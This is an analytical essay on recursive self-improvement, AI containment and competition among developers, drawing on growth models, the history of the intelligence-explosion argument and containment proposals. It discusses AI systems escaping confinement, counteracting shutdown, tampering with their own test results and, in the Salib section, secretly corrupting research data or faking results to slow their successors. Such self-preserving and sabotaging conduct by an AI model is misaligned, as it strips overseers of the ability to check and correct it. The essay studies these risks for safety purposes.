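# Recursive self-improvement, containment and the problem of competing AI developers

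## What the argument says and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have used this idea to argue that people could lose control of advanced AI. The argument's speed claim is that RSI could outpace oversight, people's ability to understand, check and correct what AI systems do and how developers build them. The containment claim is that nobody could reliably confine a sufficiently capable system that learns things nobody taught it. The competition claim, often shortened to "it only takes one", is that one developer's restraint does not prevent the danger if another developer goes ahead.

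For most of its history the argument concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, but it now bears on company policy. In a September 2026 explainer on TimesLIVE, Reuters reported that the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development because AI might soon improve on its own and escape human control. Reuters also reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has said the leading companies may want rules that burden their smaller competitors most. The motives of the people who make an argument do not determine whether it is sound, so the argument itself has to be examined.

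### How developers build a model, and where AI can take over

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A training program gradually adjusts the parameters using an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer then trains the model on expert demonstrations of good answers. More recently, developers have added trial and feedback. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a piece of code, an automatic check finds the attempts that worked, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this shift in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by more than twenty researchers from universities, institutes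 and AI companies, and note that a training run can take three months or more.

The developer chooses the data and the checks but not what the model learns from them. A model that learns to predict text about law, chemistry and computer security learns something about each subject, whether or not the developer intended it. So developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it after training. They measure how well it solves standard problems, whether it refuses dangerous requests and how much it would help an attacker. They then usually offer the model to customers over the internet and keep the parameters on their own computers. Some developers instead publish the parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Company staff start using a new model before the public does. Chan and colleagues stress this period of internal use because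 a company could automate much of its research during it without outsiders seeing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of making a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the ideas to try next. Nearly all of this happens on a computer, so AI could in principle contribute to almost any part of it. Early chatbots produced short pieces of code that an engineer pasted into a file. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code terminal, can write the whole file, run it, see what breaks and try again. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to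 the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. It says Claude is still much weaker at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

### Three things that "recursive self-improvement" can mean

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for three quite different arrangements, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. In the mildest, human researchers do the research and AI systems speed them up. In the second, AI systems design and run the experiments while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human involvement.

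Anthropic reserves the term for the last of these and says nobody has achieved it yet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark meant the same thing when he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Chan and colleagues describe a process that comes in degrees. In their account, AI systems add to a company's research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The loop can begin while people still do a large share of the work, and it tightens as that share shrinks. Writers who disagree about whether RSI has begun can therefore both be right, because they may be using different definitions.

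How much of the work people still do also affects oversight. When AI only assists researchers, they see most of the steps because they take most of them. When people supervise the AI, oversight depends entirely on whether they can tell good AI research from bad. When AI works alone, there is no human check within the process.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, drew a different distinction, based on what improves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his scheme. Some programs alter their own code without getting any better, as certain computer viruses do. Others get better at a task by a fixed method, with diminishing returns. A program with "strong" RSI gets better at improving itself, and Zhang and colleagues find that no deployed system has convincingly done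 so. Their finding is about single systems, whereas Chan and colleagues describe a loop that involves a whole company. A company's researchers and AI agents together might get better at improving AI even if none of its models could do so unaided.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has nine premises. The speed claim rests on these:

1. AI systems will come to do most or all of the work of AI research and development.
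2. Once they do, each improvement will bring the next one forward, in spite of everything that slows research down.
3. Human oversight will not speed up to match.

The containment claim rests on these:

4. Capable systems acquire knowledge and abilities that nobody set out to teach them, and developers cannot list these in advance.
5. Some such systems will have aims that they could serve better by getting past the limits around them, either because training went wrong or because a person gave them such an aim.
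6. A system needs some contact with people or other machines to be of any use, and a sufficiently capable one could exploit that contact to get out.

And the competition claim on these:

7. Several developers can build a dangerously capable system, and the later ones will not be far behind the first.
8. At least one of them will go ahead even if the others hold back.
9. A single uncontrolled system can do harm that the cautious developers can neither prevent nor repair.

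Premises 1 and 2 together imply an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Premise 2 is the more contested. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need compute (computing hardware and the time to run it), training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs can't be rushed. Growth models express part of this question as a single ratio. Even a certain explosion would not by itself defeat oversight, so the argument also needs premise 3. Chan and colleagues see considerations on both sides of that premise. People who do less of the research lose chances to spot faults in it and the expertise to do so, but AI could also accelerate research on safety.

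The containment claim does not depend on the first group of premises. The claim that confinement would be unreliable depends only on premises 4 and 6: developers cannot dependably list the abilities they must guard against, and the system has a way out. Premise 5 is needed to show that this unreliability is dangerous, because a system with nothing to gain outside would stay confined even if the barriers were weak.

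The competition claim depends mainly on premise 9, because premises 7 and 8 establish only that somebody else will build what one developer declines to build, which is true of most products. Premise 9 needs support from elsewhere, which could come from either of the other two claims or from something more ordinary, such as a model that helps criminals make weapons.

### Where the premises came from

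In 1951, Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and improve, potentially leading quickly to a machine takeover, according to Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked under Turing as a code-breaker. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1962) pictured researchers building a machine with the mind of a gifted child, teaching it how it works and asking it to design a larger and cheaper machine.

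Good's best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many authors date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first two steps are hard to fault. The last does not follow from them, because a better designer may also face a harder design problem. Premise 2 concerns whether design ability increases faster than the difficulty of the problem. Good wrongly expected such a machine within the twentieth century. He also wanted it built. His paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early, and he called it the last invention people need make, provided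 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Much of the later literature is about that proviso. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge answered in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. This analogy does not show how control would fail.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives a more detailed account. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His default scenario was a single "seed AI", designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent very quickly. He contrasted what a cautious forecaster would assume with what a cautious designer should assume. The forecaster assumes that self-improvement is slow and that someone can always pull the plug on the first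 version. The designer assumes that the AI becomes superintelligent in weeks or hours, that nobody can constrain it by force, and that there is no second chance after an unrecoverable error. Yudkowsky compared this to building a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. Most of the designer's assumptions are therefore a design standard rather than a forecast, although he did say he thought a very rapid rise was most likely. The designer must also assume that one unfriendly AI, possibly among millions, can severely damage humanity, which is a form of premise 9.

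The economist Robin Hanson disputed the speed claim in exchanges later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He expected progress to come from many firms building on one another's partial advances, while Yudkowsky expected one system to outpace the rest of the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015), in a review for the journal *Futures*, judged the book clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom argued that the pace of an explosion depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve. He also gave premise 5 its usual defence. Almost any goal, however harmless it sounds, is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid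 being shut down. His example is a machine that, without any malice, makes paperclips until it has used up everything, including people. The defence assumes a system that pursues its goal persistently and without other constraints, and whether training produces such systems is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky (2022) stated the competition claim most bluntly in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be lethal. He wrote that people cannot just decide not to build it, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He claimed that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argued, they would only delay the outcome, unless progress in both hardware and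 software stopped worldwide. He does not show how he arrived at two years or five actors, and the figures are best read as a guess at the size of the gap between the leading actor and the others.

The same list includes AlphaZero, a well-known example of learning without a teacher. This Google DeepMind program surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without learning from human games. Go is a favourable case, though, because the program can determine the winner at once from the rules. Chan and colleagues argue that trial and feedback works best where checks are quick and clear, as in mathematics and coding, while progress in biology, for example, may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. They place AI research closer to mathematics and coding, since agents can test a change and see what it does.

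### Schmidt's hospital

The version that has reached the most people is probably that of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In a talk at Harvard, Schmidt imagined an ill-intentioned person telling a computer to learn everything and to try really hard. The computer learns about French, science, people and politics. At some point it learns about electricity, finds that it needs electricity, decides that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take its supply. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribed part of the talk.

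This story is about containment. Schmidt offered it as an example of RSI, but no machine in it builds a better machine. He also passes quickly over the difficult part. A system may know that it runs on electricity, as any current chatbot does, without being disposed to get more of it, and a system that is disposed to get more can do little without the skill to break into a hospital's network. Premise 4 covers the knowledge, premise 5 the disposition and premise 6 the skill, and each needs its own evidence.

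In the same talk, Schmidt also imagined computers that talk to one another in a language people cannot follow while their joint intelligence increases. His answer to the danger was "We're going to unplug them all," and he expected a serious regulatory response as well. By December 2024 he sounded less sure. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) reported his view that people should "seriously think about unplugging" a system that can improve itself, that somebody should have a hand on the plug, and that the AI must not be able to counteract a shutdown.

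Cutting the power is a better safeguard than its critics usually allow. The largest models run in data centres that draw a great deal of power and belong to known companies, and software cannot restore power that somebody has cut. Still, the remedy works only if the operators notice the trouble in time and the system runs nowhere else. An open-weight model with copies on thousands of machines cannot be shut down by cutting the power in one place. Everyone who runs a dangerous system also has to be willing to switch it off, even if their rivals have not. If the containment claim is right, Schmidt's last condition, that the AI cannot counteract a shutdown, may not hold.

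### Why the claims can stand or fall separately

If premise 2 is false, and each generation of AI takes years and brings a smaller gain than the one before, a system might still eventually reach the level where no confinement holds. Slow progress would give people more time to study the problem, which is very valuable, but more time won't produce reliable confinement if reliable confinement is impossible. If instead progress were very fast but happened inside a single well-run project with no close rival, the competition claim would not apply, but the project's staff would still face the full difficulty that the speed claim describes.

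Containment could also hold while oversight failed. If a system improved itself on isolated machines and never escaped, the people running it would still want to use its discoveries, and they would then be acting on research they could not check.

The speed and competition claims are in tension. In a very fast explosion, a small lead becomes a large one, and Bostrom thought the first project might get so far ahead that no rival could oppose it. A competitor two years behind would then hardly matter. In a slow explosion, rivals stay close, but overseers have more time. Anyone who makes both claims at full strength has to explain how rivals could keep up with a leader whose AI is rapidly improving itself. The usual explanation is that they don't have to, because the competition claim is about a leader who stops. That leader's explosion never happens, so rivals can catch up within the two years.

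## Growth models: how fast self-improvement could go

Premise 2, that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, holds only if the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries. Economists have modelled these two effects for decades in ordinary economies, where the number of researchers rises while ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues apply the simplest of these models to AI.

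### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, which means roughly how much work AI can do on a fixed stock of computers. If a developer finds a way to run the same system on half as many chips, A doubles. Let E stand for the amount of research labour. The speed of progress is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

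As long as people do the research, E grows slowly. Now suppose that AI does all of it. An improvement that halves the chips each AI researcher needs lets the developer run twice as many of them, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting E = kA into the equation, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises along with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

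For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average the estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. That gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements alone have recently taken to halve the compute needed to train a system of given ability. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Rounded up to nine, these take

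4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months start when AI does all the research, and no company has reached that stage.

The result depends heavily on r, and the estimates of r are imprecise. For one of the three subfields, the 90% interval runs from 0.727 up to about 2.09. For another it is wider, from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for the remaining subfield, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. If r is 0.727 and β stays at 1.01, λ is about 0.73, and each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before.

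| Doubling of A | Months it takes, r = 1.39 | Total months | Months it takes, r = 0.727 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 34 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 60 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 98 |

With the lower value, the same nine doublings take more than eight years, and by the end progress has slowed to less than a fifth of its original pace. Both columns are consistent with the data for a single subfield.

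Knowing r precisely would not settle the timing, because r determines only whether progress accelerates. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and follows the usual practice of capping λ at 1, since extra researchers tend to get in one another's way. The worked example uses a λ of 1.40, well above that limit. Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 puts β at 0.72, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

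### How large the workforce would be, and how much of it could be useful

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run once AI systems reached expert level. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10^13 of them a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily capacity by this average gives 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, they estimate a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers a frontier company employs.

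The largest assumption is that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the central estimate would fall to 200,000. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. But the workforce would grow. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and better software accounts for a substantial part of that. Chan and colleagues write that at full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

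Millions of researchers may not all be able to do useful work at once. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, asks readers to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard model has no such limit, so enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast in the model.

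Trammell's remedy is to add to the model the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the labour available and the labour this technology can absorb. If the technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it only sustains ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and finding the point where additional agents mostly repeat work. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion, and he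 notes that AI researchers would have some advantages over people, such as being able to start with identical knowledge and not leaving to found a competitor.

### What r leaves out

The standard model puts everything that makes AI better into the single quantity A. Chan and colleagues find this frustrating, because better AI can mean a cheaper system or a more able one, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. A cheaper system clearly enlarges the workforce, but existing estimates of r mostly track how cheaply developers can train a system rather than run it. The estimates also come from years in which developers' computing capacity grew enormously. Some methods work much better at large scale, so part of the progress credited to software may have come from hardware. If so, r would be lower once hardware stopped growing. On the other hand, r could be higher than estimated, because most estimates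 leave out what developers gain by improving a model after its main training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around that last possibility. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, observes that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He replaces A with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks,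 and its total workforce doesn't grow. An explosion needs both, and the slower one limits its speed. It doesn't need full automation, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, with the same threshold of 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

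The 49% fairly reflects how inconclusive the historical record is, but the model behind it covers only the compute used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs would use up the available compute first. Including that possibility would lower the figure.

### Compute, data and the work that people still do

If a research team grows a thousandfold but its number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, lists shortages of compute for experiments, compute for training and human labour among the things that could hold back progress. Compute for experiments has received the most attention, partly because economists already have a tool for analysing that shortage.

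That tool is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more thought, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and compute start with equal weight, a millionfold increase in labour with compute fixed doesn't quite double research effort.

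Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to the standard model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find over time. They consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

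To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by shifting their spending heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers must be good substitutes. This approach gives an estimate of 2.58, well above 1. But the largest models also grew over the same period, and experiments may have to be huge to reveal anything about a huge model. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, instead of raw compute, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

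Both estimates are weakly supported. The data set has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year covered. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over most of the period, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their work does establish that the key question is whether researchers can learn what works in a very large model by experimenting on small ones. Chan and colleagues report that some extrapolation from very small scales already succeeds and that more research could plausibly improve it, but that nobody knows how far it can go.

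Compute could also run short partway through an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's view that, if experiments and ideas need each other, software could speed up progress only until compute became the limit. In an online discussion of his paper, Whitfill agreed that σ might fall over time, so an explosion could run for a while and then fizzle. Even a short explosion could carry AI far past the point where people understand it.

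Training data also limits self-improvement. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than they are. Learning from trial and feedback avoids both problems, but only where results can be checked quickly, so a company's systems might improve explosively at AI research but slowly at subjects such as biology. Even an AI with such uneven abilities could produce research that people find hard to follow.

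*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) deals most directly with tasks that resist automation. It models many research sectors at once, with discoveries in one helping the others and the resulting economic growth paying for more research. In a simulation with fully automated software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that still need people don't prevent this, provided the list of such tasks shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay on the list longest or how much they would slow the rest. The simulation therefore shows only that growth could still explode if a few tasks resist automation.

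### Generation time

Training runs are a more difficult obstacle, because the standard model doesn't include them. A large training run can take three months today. In the worked example with r = 1.39, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. For progress to keep that pace, either training has to become much faster or several doublings have to happen within one run.

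In his paper on this problem, Ord writes the standard equation as dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. (He calls this exponent r, but it is not the ratio λ/β, although both cross 1 at the same point.) If p is above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With the figures from the worked example, A becomes infinite after about 19 months, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects this to happen, and takes the asymptote as a sign that the model must fail before that date.

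He shows first that growth can accelerate forever without an asymptote. Suppose each of A researchers contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A). The growth rate keeps rising and A eventually exceeds any exponential, but it remains finite at every date. Among equations that model progress as continuous, only a narrow range of cases behaves this way.

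The conclusions change if progress comes in rounds, from one AI system to its successor. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. If generation time stays above some minimum greater than zero, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite, however large the gains are. A vertical asymptote requires generation time to approach zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generations of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. But the total grows without limit for generations of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, even though they also shrink towards zero.

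The size of the gains hardly affects whether growth has a vertical asymptote, as Ord illustrates with two extreme cases. In the first, every round multiplies A by 2^A, but the nth generation takes 1/n units of time, and there is no asymptote. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and there is an asymptote. The only requirement on the gains is that they eventually add up to more than any fixed amount.

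Ord thinks generation time will reach a minimum. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. A system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes so little of what makes AI good at research that the gains would soon run out. He finds it quite plausible that growth will accelerate while machines take over from people and generation time falls. It would then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed and finally level off at some limit, without ever becoming infinite.

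This is a strong objection to taking the asymptote literally, and it applies equally to the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues. It is a much weaker objection to the speed claim. Ord warns that RSI could be dangerous even if it left the shape of the curve unchanged and only made everything ten times faster, which would bring a decade of progress every year. A floor on generation time can also make oversight harder. If software quality doubles every two weeks while a training run still takes three months, overseers get time between generations, but each new system is six doublings, or 64 times, ahead of the one before.

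### Would AI systems build their successors?

All these models assume that AI systems will do the research. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that they might have reasons not to. If a more capable system with different goals is a danger to the people who build it, as the standard case for AI risk holds, it is also a danger to a less capable AI that builds it. An AI that created a stronger rival would make its own goal harder to achieve. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" for convenience and says that his argument doesn't depend on AI having mental states.

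Salib argues that an AI couldn't count on giving its successor the same goal, because training doesn't reliably instil the goal the trainer has in mind. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half of them were useless. It had learned a goal that was only correlated with the rewarded one. An AI that trained a successor would face the same problem, and it couldn't copy its own learned goals across, because nobody knows how to find them among billions of parameters.

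Salib argues that whether this stops self-improvement depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI and making a successor share its goals. He thinks they are by far most likely to arrive in that order, since most people can grasp the danger, few can do advanced AI research and nobody can yet guarantee a system's goals. AI systems would then go through a period when they could build better ones but had reason to wait. He predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

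That qualification weakens the argument considerably, because companies decide what their AI systems work on, and the systems already do much of the work on their own successors when asked to. Salib concedes that people could push AI past human level themselves, and that they might do it with tool-like systems, which his argument doesn't cover because they lack any awareness of their own goals and so have no reason to hesitate.

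Some improvements also carry little risk for the system that makes them. Faster chips don't change its goals, and additional copies of it don't seem to either. Salib answers that a copy whose goal refers to itself would compete with the original, and that a large increase in speed might change a system's goals. He accepts, however, that improving hardware is comparatively safe. An AI could also have a reason to take the risk. If its developer is going to replace it next year anyway, a successor that shares some of its goals may serve those goals better than one that shares none.

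The objection also offers limited reassurance, because it assumes systems that persistently pursue their own goals, which is premise 5 of the containment claim. The slowdown would have to come from AI systems that disobey. Salib suggests they might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead nowhere. A company whose AI did that would progress more slowly, but it would already have lost oversight.

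### A review that takes three months

Self-improvement can outpace review even if each generation is built only a little faster than the last. Suppose a company's AI takes six months to build its first successor, and each later generation takes 80% as long as the one before. A single team of reviewers needs three months to check a system properly and can check only one at a time.

For the first four generations, the reviewers have time to spare. The fourth system takes 3.1 months to build and is ready about 18 months after the start. The fifth takes less than two and a half months, and from then on new systems arrive faster than the reviewers can check them. When the tenth is ready, after almost 27 months, the reviewers have only just finished checking the sixth.

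The generation times in this example add up to 30 months, so it meets Ord's condition for an asymptote, but the reviewers' backlog doesn't depend on the asymptote. If generation time falls to two months and stays there, growth never becomes infinite, but the company produces three systems every six months while its reviewers check two, so the backlog grows by one system every six months. If generation time stops falling at four months, the reviewers can keep up indefinitely, even if every system is twice as good as the last, as long as a check still takes three months.

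A bigger jump between systems would lengthen the check by giving reviewers more to understand, while AI tools might shorten it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can check automated research at that speed. The comparison also shows that r alone doesn't determine whether reviewers have enough time. The generation time may already be too short for them when r is below 1, and when r is above 1 it may fall only to a floor that still leaves them enough time.

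The company could instead make each system wait for its review to finish before working on its successor. The reviewers would then never fall behind, but every generation after the first would take three months longer. The tenth system would arrive after almost 54 months instead of 27, so a rival that skipped the reviews would get there in about half the time.

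## Theory of containment: can an AI system be confined?

A developer that holds back each new system for review must contain it in the meantime. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out what this requires. People must stop the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission, and they must be able to trust what they observe while they test it. A system that can alter its own test results defeats the purpose of testing it, even if it never gets out.

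### The main proposals

Physical isolation means running the system on computers with no network connection, in a room that blocks radio signals, with very few people allowed near it. A sandbox is a cheaper substitute, a walled-off environment on an ordinary machine where software controls what the system may read, write or contact. That software, like any large program, contains mistakes.

Other proposals limit the system's job. An oracle is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines ways of controlling one. It describes considerable difficulties even with so narrow a role, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. More computing power or control over which questions people ask would help an oracle find good answers.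 The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* objects that a very powerful system that doesn't share people's values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Like premise 5, this objection assumes that the system pursues good answers as a goal rather than just producing them.

Operators can also limit how much information an oracle's answers carry. If the oracle must pick one of eight answers that people wrote beforehand, each reply carries only three bits of information (2³ = 8). Such an oracle could choose among eight bridge designs but couldn't propose a new one.

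A different design is meant to remove the oracle's reason to influence its readers. On some occasions, chosen at random, nobody sees the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened. Only those occasions count towards the oracle's reward, so it does best by answering as if nobody will read the answer. This suits a question such as what a share price will be tomorrow, but not "how can we cure this disease?", because somebody has to read the answer and act on it before there is any result to score. The design also works only if training produces a system that pursues this reward.

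The last resort is an off switch, or a tripwire that shuts the system down automatically when it does something forbidden. A switch that depends on people may be too slow. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) mentions the Knight Capital Group, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes to a malfunctioning trading algorithm. That program was not trying to avoid shutdown, but Bostrom's argument about goals implies that a more capable system might. Designers can try to make a system indifferent to its off switch, but then it would have no reason to keep the switch working and could disable it by accident.

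### Useful outputs are channels of influence

People build AI systems for their outputs, and an output is useful to them only if it changes something in the world. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes the extreme case of a system shut in a metal cage that blocks all signals. Its makers would give up the enormous benefits they built it for.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010, as Fox recounts, that developers keep advanced AI inside simulated worlds until they understand how it behaves. A leakproof world would have to keep information about the real world out as well as keep the system in, because a system that knows about its makers can adapt its behaviour to them. But a system that knows nothing about the real world can't help with real problems, as Chalmers pointed out. Today's language models don't meet the condition for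 a leakproof world, since developers train them on text that people wrote.

Even watching a sealed simulation lets information out. If the operators use what they see to decide whether to release the system, its behaviour influences their decision. When engineers run code that a confined system wrote, they themselves move its output out of confinement.

How much must be given up for safety depends heavily on the task, however. Suppose an oracle may produce only formal proofs of mathematical statements, and a small program checks each proof and displays "valid" or "invalid". Mathematicians can then learn whether the oracle has proved a statement without reading the proof. Few tasks can be checked this way. People have to judge a new drug or a plan for an economy themselves, and any harm might appear only years later.

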